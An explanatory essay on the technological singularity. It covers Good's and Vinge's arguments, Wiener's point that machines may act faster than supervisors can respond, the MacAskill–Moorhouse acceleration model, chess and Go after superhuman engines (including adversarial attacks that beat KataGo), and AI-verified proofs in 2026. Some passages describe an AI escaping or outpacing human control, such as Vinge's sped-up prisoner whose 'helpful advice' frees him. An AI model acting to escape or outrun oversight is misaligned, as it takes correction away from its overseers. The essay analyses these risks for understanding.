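# Whether humans can keep pace with AI-driven change, and what losing influence over history would look like

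## The claim that machines will outrun human history

The technological singularity is a supposed break in history after which machines, rather than people, drive change. "Rupture" is a plainer and less ambiguous word, because writers have used "singularity" in several senses. In the usual account, AI systems come to lead science, manufacturing and the arts, and advance them faster than people can follow. Mathematicians were discussing a similar idea in the 1950s, science fiction writers took it up in the 1980s, and by 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies were publicly saying that it had begun.

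Most versions of the claim rest on an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. This mechanism is called recursive self-improvement. In its strong sense, the term means that AI systems develop more capable successors without human involvement, which no company has achieved yet. The early texts disagree about what people would lose if one did.

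### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a memoir of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence, in Ulam's words, not von Neumann's, and it doesn't mention machine intelligence. Von Neumann's own essay on the subject, *Can We Survive Technology* (1955), published in Fortune, traces the crisis to a world that had become too small and too badly organised for its technology.

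Others were already thinking about the machines. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, and the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 of an "explosion" that would follow once a machine could design a better one. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes both. The full argument came in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the inference, and in Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, it runs roughly like this:

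1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine does it better than people do.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design.
3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine itself, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The new machine stands to its designer as the first one stood to people, so it can do the same again, and so on up.

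Chalmers also gives a version of the argument with timescales. Its premises are that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and, within further decades, AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will, or a deliberate effort to stop AI development.

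For this to work, intelligence has to be measurable and comparable across systems, skill at designing machines has to rise with it, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. If the second machine improves on the first by 10 points, the third on the second by 5, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than its designer but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good's reasoning shows that the improvements never end, but not that they add up to a large gain or how long each one takes.

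Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People tend to leave out that condition when they quote him.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* is his January 1983 column in the magazine Omni. He wrote there that once intelligences greater than ours exist, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He was partly complaining that a science fiction writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

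Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made a longer case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought that greater-than-human intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Animals adapt to problems, he reasoned, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run what-if simulations in their heads. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be about as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

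Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also disagreed with Good about docility. He saw no reason why an ultraintelligent machine should be a tool of people, when people are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He did not expect governments to hold back the development of such machines, since every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage that a ban would hand to somebody else. He allowed that the singularity might never happen. Computer hardware might level off because nobody could automate the work of designing it, leaving the world with very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

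Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. The period Vinge predicted has not yet ended. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected statements from people who build the leading systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk said much the same, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing in the foothills, and Anthropic said that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. These people and companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Axios also now uses "singularity" for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is a much lower bar than Vinge's. According to the same article, people still chose the research goals, validated the results and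 oversaw the computing.

### Too fast, incomprehensible, unpredictable

People use the word "singularity" for at least three claims. Ulam's sentence is mostly about change that becomes too fast for people to absorb. Vinge's 1983 column is about results that people cannot comprehend. In an interview quoted by Elon University, Vinge explained that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", which is a claim about prediction. Chalmers cites a similar sorting by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished the accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion schools. An intelligence explosion, though, is a cause that could produce any of the three effects or none of them.

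No one of these effects entails another, and some ordinary cases are enough to show it.

Engineers multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about a million-fold in forty years. That is roughly twenty doublings, or about one every two years. This is very fast compared with most industries, yet engineers understood the chips they were making, and the industry used the trend to plan years ahead. So change can be fast and still be understandable and predictable.

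Aspirin is the reverse case. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body, but nobody was in a hurry and its main effects were predictable.

Events can be unpredictable even when they move at a human pace and historians can explain them well enough afterwards, as post-war politics shows. Ulam recalls that most of his friend von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were right. After 1945 von Neumann, one of the best minds of the century, thought another calamity was extremely likely to come almost at once, but it did not.

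Machines could bring all three effects at once, and the effects tend to reinforce each other because a fast process leaves less time for study, and people find it harder to forecast the details of something they do not understand. But the remedies differ. Delay helps with speed, but it helps with incomprehension only if people lacked time, and it may not help with prediction at all.

### The argument from speed

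The argument from speed is the simplest of the three because it doesn't require a machine cleverer than a person. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made it in the journal *Science*, in an article titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) warned that people are slow, so their control over a fast machine may come too late to have any effect. The line under the article's title describes machines developing unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers".

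A supervisor needs some time, *h*, to notice that something is wrong, work out what it means, and act. There is also some time, *m*, between the machine's first wrong move and the first irreversible harm. The supervisor controls the machine only while *h* is smaller than *m*. If *h* is ten minutes and *m* is a day, the supervisor has plenty of time. But if the machine becomes a thousand times faster, without becoming any more intelligent, *m* falls to about 86 seconds. The supervisor still needs ten minutes, so the harm occurs before they can respond.

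Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns before the master returns. The broom is dangerous because it works quickly and the boy cannot stop it, not because it is clever. Wiener's other example was a machine that plans wars by the rules of a game. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win on points. When nobody can correct a machine while it runs, its goal has to be right at the start. This requirement is now called alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Wiener's worry now applies most directly to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

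A mind can think faster than a human without thinking better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind with more than extra speed. He suggested that a sped-up dog's mind might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, between a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which thinks better.

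Vinge took even the weak kind seriously. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, so that one day for them is some 2,700 years for him. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Still, the difference between a faster mind and a better one affects what people can hope to follow. A mind that is only faster produces an enormous backlog of work that a person could in principle read. People can deal with that backlog by sampling it, sharing it out, or making the machine wait, though waiting might achieve nothing with a better mind.

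Faster machines can also speed up their own improvement. In the argument for what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, computers double in speed every two years, and then machines take over the design work. A machine that runs twice as fast does two years of work in one, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, which means infinitely many doublings in four years. Chalmers says physical limits make this impossible, though those limits may lie far above human speed. He also notes that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. A more practical problem is that the sum includes only thinking time. If a factory needs three months to make the new chip, no round can take less than three months, however fast the designers are.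 The factory is then a bottleneck, a step that people cannot speed up as much as the rest and that limits the speed of the whole process.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, pilots cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, the course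 they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would just happen sooner. Problems arise when some things stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reverse the thought experiment, imagining that the century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a long waking day. Institutions are slow too. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. In a world moving ten times faster, as much would change during 15 days' notice as changes in five months now.

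The same calculation gives a worse result for legislation. If change comes ten times faster, a law that takes five years to pass arrives after fifty years' worth of change, like rules drafted for the computers of 1975 and brought into force, unaltered, in 2025. In general, a process that takes *L* years in a world moving *a* times faster ends after *a* × *L* years' worth of change, or *a* × *L* / *b* if the process itself speeds up by a factor of *b*. A parliament that used AI to halve its five years would still be twenty-five years behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, perhaps a lot, but they think the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will still set the limit.

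The argument for expecting such a pace compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution, was growing at least 25-fold a year. They attributed about tenfold of this to the falling cost of running a model of given ability, and a further 2.5-fold to companies adding computers to run models on. While AI does a small share of research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total begins to grow at something like the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two.

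More effort does not mean proportionally more progress. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance costs more, and researchers who work side by side duplicate one another. Growth economists usually write this as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 stands for the duplication, and φ below 1 for the growing difficulty. With a simple model of this family MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. In their conservative case training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, and AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is about ten-million-fold over ten years, enough in the model for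 three hundred years' worth of progress. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the low end at ten-billion-fold, which does not fit their own table, but the smaller number is already more than they need.)

So the argument does not depend on Good's explosion. They treat that separately, as a feedback loop in software. They say the loop would accelerate only if each doubling of research input yielded at least a doubling of software performance, over many rounds, a condition Good's reasoning left out. They put the chance of this at roughly even, based on past efficiency gains in software.

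The margin of several orders of magnitude is in computation, and it is uncertain how much progress that computation would produce. If drug trials or pilot plants are the bottleneck, a million times more thought may add little. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in effort tenfold, to 10,000-fold, though this allowance is an assumption rather than an estimate from data. They also argue that the bottleneck may limit progress less than it seems, because abundant thought would go into choosing far better experiments, and simulations could replace some of them. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and theory could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still.

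That reply about averages is sound arithmetic, but it implies that the fifty-year figure holds only in fields where change really does run at ten times its old speed. If medicine stood still, for example, a parliament would not be fifty years behind on it. In fields that depend on slow physical work, the figure could be far too high. The thought experiment is most useful for showing how delay and speed multiply. As a forecast, it depends on trends from early 2025, and the AI companies' later measurements of their own research are a more direct test.

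### What it means to keep pace

People can keep pace with machines in three senses. They can contribute something the machine lacks, understand what it did and why, or steer, meaning they can change the outcome before it is settled.

A person can understand, steer or contribute to change without doing the other two. In Good's future, people no longer contribute because the machine makes all further inventions, but they still steer as long as it stays docile. Wiener's apprentice understands exactly what the broom is doing but cannot steer it. Someone can steer a machine by cutting its power without understanding how it works, and an engineer may contribute a useful part to a system whose purpose other people chose long ago.

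No individual has ever understood everything. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no one could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. Mathematicians together still understood all of it, in the sense that for each part, someone could explain it and find the mistakes. Machines' work should be held to the same standard, and would fail it only where nobody could do this in time to be useful.

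Human influence over history is the degree to which human choices, made with some grasp of their effects, decide what happens to civilisation, and to which people can later reverse those choices. The definition requires some grasp of effects because someone who pulls levers blindly may decide the outcome without governing it. Human influence was never complete. No one decided on the Industrial Revolution, and epidemics have overturned the plans of many governments. The fair comparison is therefore with the patchy influence people have had.

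Under this definition, influence depends mostly on steering. Contribution is not directly part of it, since the owners of a firm can direct work that none of them could do themselves. But rulers and employers have often listened to people because they needed work that those people could withhold. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of this kind of influence as machines replace people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. The requirement that people can reverse a choice concerns a different danger called lock-in, in which values or rulers become fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct them. People could cause lock-in with full understanding of what they were doing and still leave later generations with no influence.

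## Go and chess after machines surpassed the best players

Chess and Go offer the longest good record of skilled people living with machines that outplay them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the world's top players in 2016. Players had been writing down their games for generations, so researchers can compare how people played before and after machines surpassed them.

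### AlphaGo and the professionals

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, competing for territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. People still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only the machine had, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Lee said after the match, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

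Other professionals seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They scored each move with KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52% chance when KataGo's gave 55% scores 97.

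Shin and colleagues measured novelty without a Go program. For each game, they found the first move that made the sequence so far different from any earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when superhuman programs became available to players. Novelty had been drifting down because the stock of known sequences kept growing, but it jumped at about the same time. Shin and colleagues estimate from a regression that familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. These amounts are small for a single move, but they add up over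 the thirty moves each player makes in a game's first sixty.

Memorising the machine's moves cannot fully explain this improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Professionals also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer have applied.

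The study has two weaknesses. Players train with programs much like KataGo, so KataGo may overrate moves that resemble its own. The study is also a before-and-after comparison, so its results may partly reflect other changes after 2016. Older evidence from chess helps with the second problem, because chess computers reached different players at different times. This allowed Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, to separate the computers' effect from general trends. Players who trained with the computers improved, but they did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers did not make them. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that Go players make better decisions when they can observe a program's reasoning.

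### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the new programs were doing. Schut and colleagues tried to extract the knowledge directly, from DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without studying any human games. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions tend to involve things the program learned late in its training.
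2. AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play before it moves. For each position the researchers compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, using the internal numbers, *z*, that its neural network produces for each board. They searched for a non-zero vector *v*, with as few active entries as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \ge v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

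   The vector represents a concept, meaning something that the chosen line has more of. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and kept the concept only if this student then did better on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

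The surviving concepts have no names, so the researchers taught them through puzzles. In one, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to its proper square. The grandmaster moved the bishop to that square immediately. The provoked pawn move leaves a weakness near the opponent's king, so several moves later AlphaZero can give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

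Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best few dozen players in the world. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to a rise from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12 for the first player, 4 to 7 out of 12 for the second, 3 to 5 out of 12 for the third, and 6 to 7 out of 16 for the fourth. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

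All four improved, but the last player solved only one more puzzle than before. There was no comparison group that skipped the lesson, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Players may also have just learned to expect strange moves. On at least one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, but it gives little indication of how much. The share of candidate concepts discarded, 97.6%, doesn't measure that either, since many of them were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

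### Teams of people and engines

For a while, people could make chess programs, known as engines, stronger as well as learn from them. In 1998 Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults an engine during the game. Engines were better than people at calculating but worse at long-term planning. Freestyle tournaments later let teams combine several people and engines. In events held between 2005 and 2008, these teams, known as centaurs, did better than the best people and the best machines alone, as Shoresh (2024) recounts in *Modeling the Centaur*.

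A review of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse in such results. If *P* is performance, *H* the person and *A* the engine, then

$$\text{augmentation} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\text{synergy} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Suppose a person rated 2800 works with an engine rated 3600, and together they play at 3590. The team is 790 points stronger than the person alone but 10 points weaker than the engine alone. In 2005, such teams, called centaurs, had positive synergy, meaning they played better than either partner could alone. Once an engine is far stronger than the person, the person has few chances to improve on the engine's moves and many chances to spoil them, so synergy can easily turn negative.

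*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess tournaments, centaur tournaments (for human-engine teams), and tournaments where engines play alone but people select and tune them. Chess skill predicted results only in the ordinary tournaments. In the other two, results depended on how well people handled the engines, a skill that was unrelated or even negatively related to playing strength. Because centaurs played other centaurs, the results show which people made better partners for an engine, but not whether a team would have beaten its own engine playing alone.

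Wins later became rare in top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, is pessimistic about the game's future. In *Artificial Intelligence and Correspondence Chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards needed a margin of only two, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. As late as 2017, he beat the Russian champion with a new opening move that engines rejected unless they searched deeply. He dates the change to a new generation of engines that use neural networks, and reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win. In the championship final, he thought he had found a winning plan, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw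 after 50.

So many draws suggest that people no longer add enough to win games. They don't prove that people add nothing, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and two excellent teams would then draw whether or not their human members helped. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards calls it a fantasy that anyone with a laptop and an engine could hold a correspondence grandmaster to a draw, and says that a person who understands the machine can still beat it. A match between expert teams and the same engines running alone, with equal hardware and time, would settle the question. Without such a match, the evidence that the human advantage has disappeared is strong but indirect.

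In a simulation, Shoresh paired a superhuman engine with a program that imitates human players and found a high potential for synergy in principle. Shoresh also trained a network to recognise which of the two had the advantage in a given position, and it did this better than an expert. Human-like moves might therefore still help an engine, with another machine deciding when to use them.

### The blind spot in Go programs

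Go programs turned out to have a weakness that no strong human player has. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

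People can learn the trick and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo. The same attack worked on several other leading Go programs. A different program found the flaw, but once people had seen it, they could explain it to a beginner in a few minutes.

Repairing KataGo was much harder. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developers had added positions with such rings to its practice games. For the second, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program on a different kind of neural network. The table gives results for programs that searched heavily before each move. About 64 search steps are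 enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped each repaired program handle the attacks it had trained on, and made new ones harder to find. But Tseng and colleagues always found another, usually a variation on the same ring so slight that a human player would hardly notice the difference. After the nine rounds, they trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the repaired program. It still won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, though only 4% when the program used 4,096.

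### How far the games carry over

Several features of board games make it easier for people to keep pace. A Go program waits for its opponent to move, and losing a game does no lasting harm, so Wiener's problem of a machine that acts before its supervisor can respond does not arise. The rules are also fixed, and every game ends in a result that anyone can check, which is why KataGo could grade millions of human moves. Computers can similarly verify mathematical proofs, but a government choosing an economic policy has no comparable check.

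People also kept control of competitive chess after machines surpassed them. Chess federations ban engines from ordinary tournaments, and audiences still want to watch people play. *Understanding transformative effects of AI on the international chess community* describes players who adopted engines as a resource for competing with one another. There are still human champions because people made a separate competition for them. Few businesses or armies could exclude stronger machines in this way, because a rival that used them would win.

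Correspondence chess is the closer comparison for markets and arms races. Its rules allow engines, so a player who refuses to use one will fall behind, and people now make little visible difference to the results. They can still change the rules, however. In 2023 the sport's governing body considered a new tiebreaker to encourage more competitive play. A market or an arms race may have no governing body with that power.

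The blind spots are likely to be a bigger problem outside games. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because Go programs should be easy to make robust, since an opponent has a limited set of legal moves and the programs train against an opponent from the start. Even so, players had been studying with superhuman programs for about five years before Wang and colleagues published the flaw, and only a program trained to look for weaknesses found it.

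## Mathematics in 2026: machine-written proofs and the work of checking them

In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can grade the work, no matter how hard the work was to do. During 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems, and they produced proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them. By December computers had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, but no person yet fully understood the proof.

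### From test problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

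Open problems, unlike test problems, have no known answers, and an early claim that AI had solved some of them was refuted within days. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

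A much stronger claim came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had proposed that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows barely faster than *n*. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, told reporters he was impressed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results and reported that the disproof had already inspired further work. Experts who read the new results closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

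The first Millennium Prize Problem solved by a machine concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven problems. This one is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours putting the result into a form that a computer can check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the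 cost of the computing at six to ten million dollars.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Three weeks later OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. The proof addresses half of another Millennium problem.

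On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Few people expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

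### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that works as a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. To see how it works, suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. They write the statement in Lean, which needs a definition of "even". A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*.
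2. They give the proof. If *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, then *r* + *s* is the number they need for *a* + *b*. Authors usually type short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into a proof with every step filled in.
3. A small part of Lean called the kernel goes through the expanded proof. It checks that each step correctly applies a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem. Here it has to confirm that (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) equals (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*).
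4. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. If they all pass, later proofs can use the theorem.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The kernel could still contain a mistake, since Lean has had bugs like any other software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

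Volunteers ran most of the available checks on Alpöge's proof within two days. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) lists them. All 175,187 files compiled, and a search found no "sorry", the word that lets a Lean author leave a step unproved. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and four independently written kernels accepted the proof. On 21 November, the two organisations that look after Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it.

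One of those kernels took about 28 minutes and another about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person reading one line every ten seconds (an assumed pace, and too fast to take much in) would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years, to read the same code.

### What a verified proof leaves to people

According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), Lean's kernel verifies that the code proves the proposition Lean was given, relative to the definitions and axioms in use. People still have to check that this is the proposition they care about. For instance, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. A theorem that *a* − *b* is never less than zero is therefore true of these numbers, but a careless reader could mistake it for a claim about ordinary subtraction, which would be false.

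For the Riemann hypothesis, checking that the formal statement meant the right thing was fairly easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of it over a year before Alpöge announced his proof. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, so he could not choose a convenient wording. Volunteers confirmed with two separate tools that his final theorem matched it, and read the definitions behind it by hand. People only had to agree on what a short statement meant, because machines handled the 17 million lines of the proof.

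For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released both a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they do not match. In one lemma, the paper's argument needs four additional derivatives but the Lean theorem it cites uses five, so the verified result is weaker than the one in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, Lean has not checked the argument that people would read in the paper to learn why the theorem is true.

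Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI's construction uses an outside force, such as stirring, to push the fluid. Clay's rules allow this, but the construction left open the harder version without a force. Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster claimed that version in a 79-page paper on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they didn't release a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so others could not fully check the paper.

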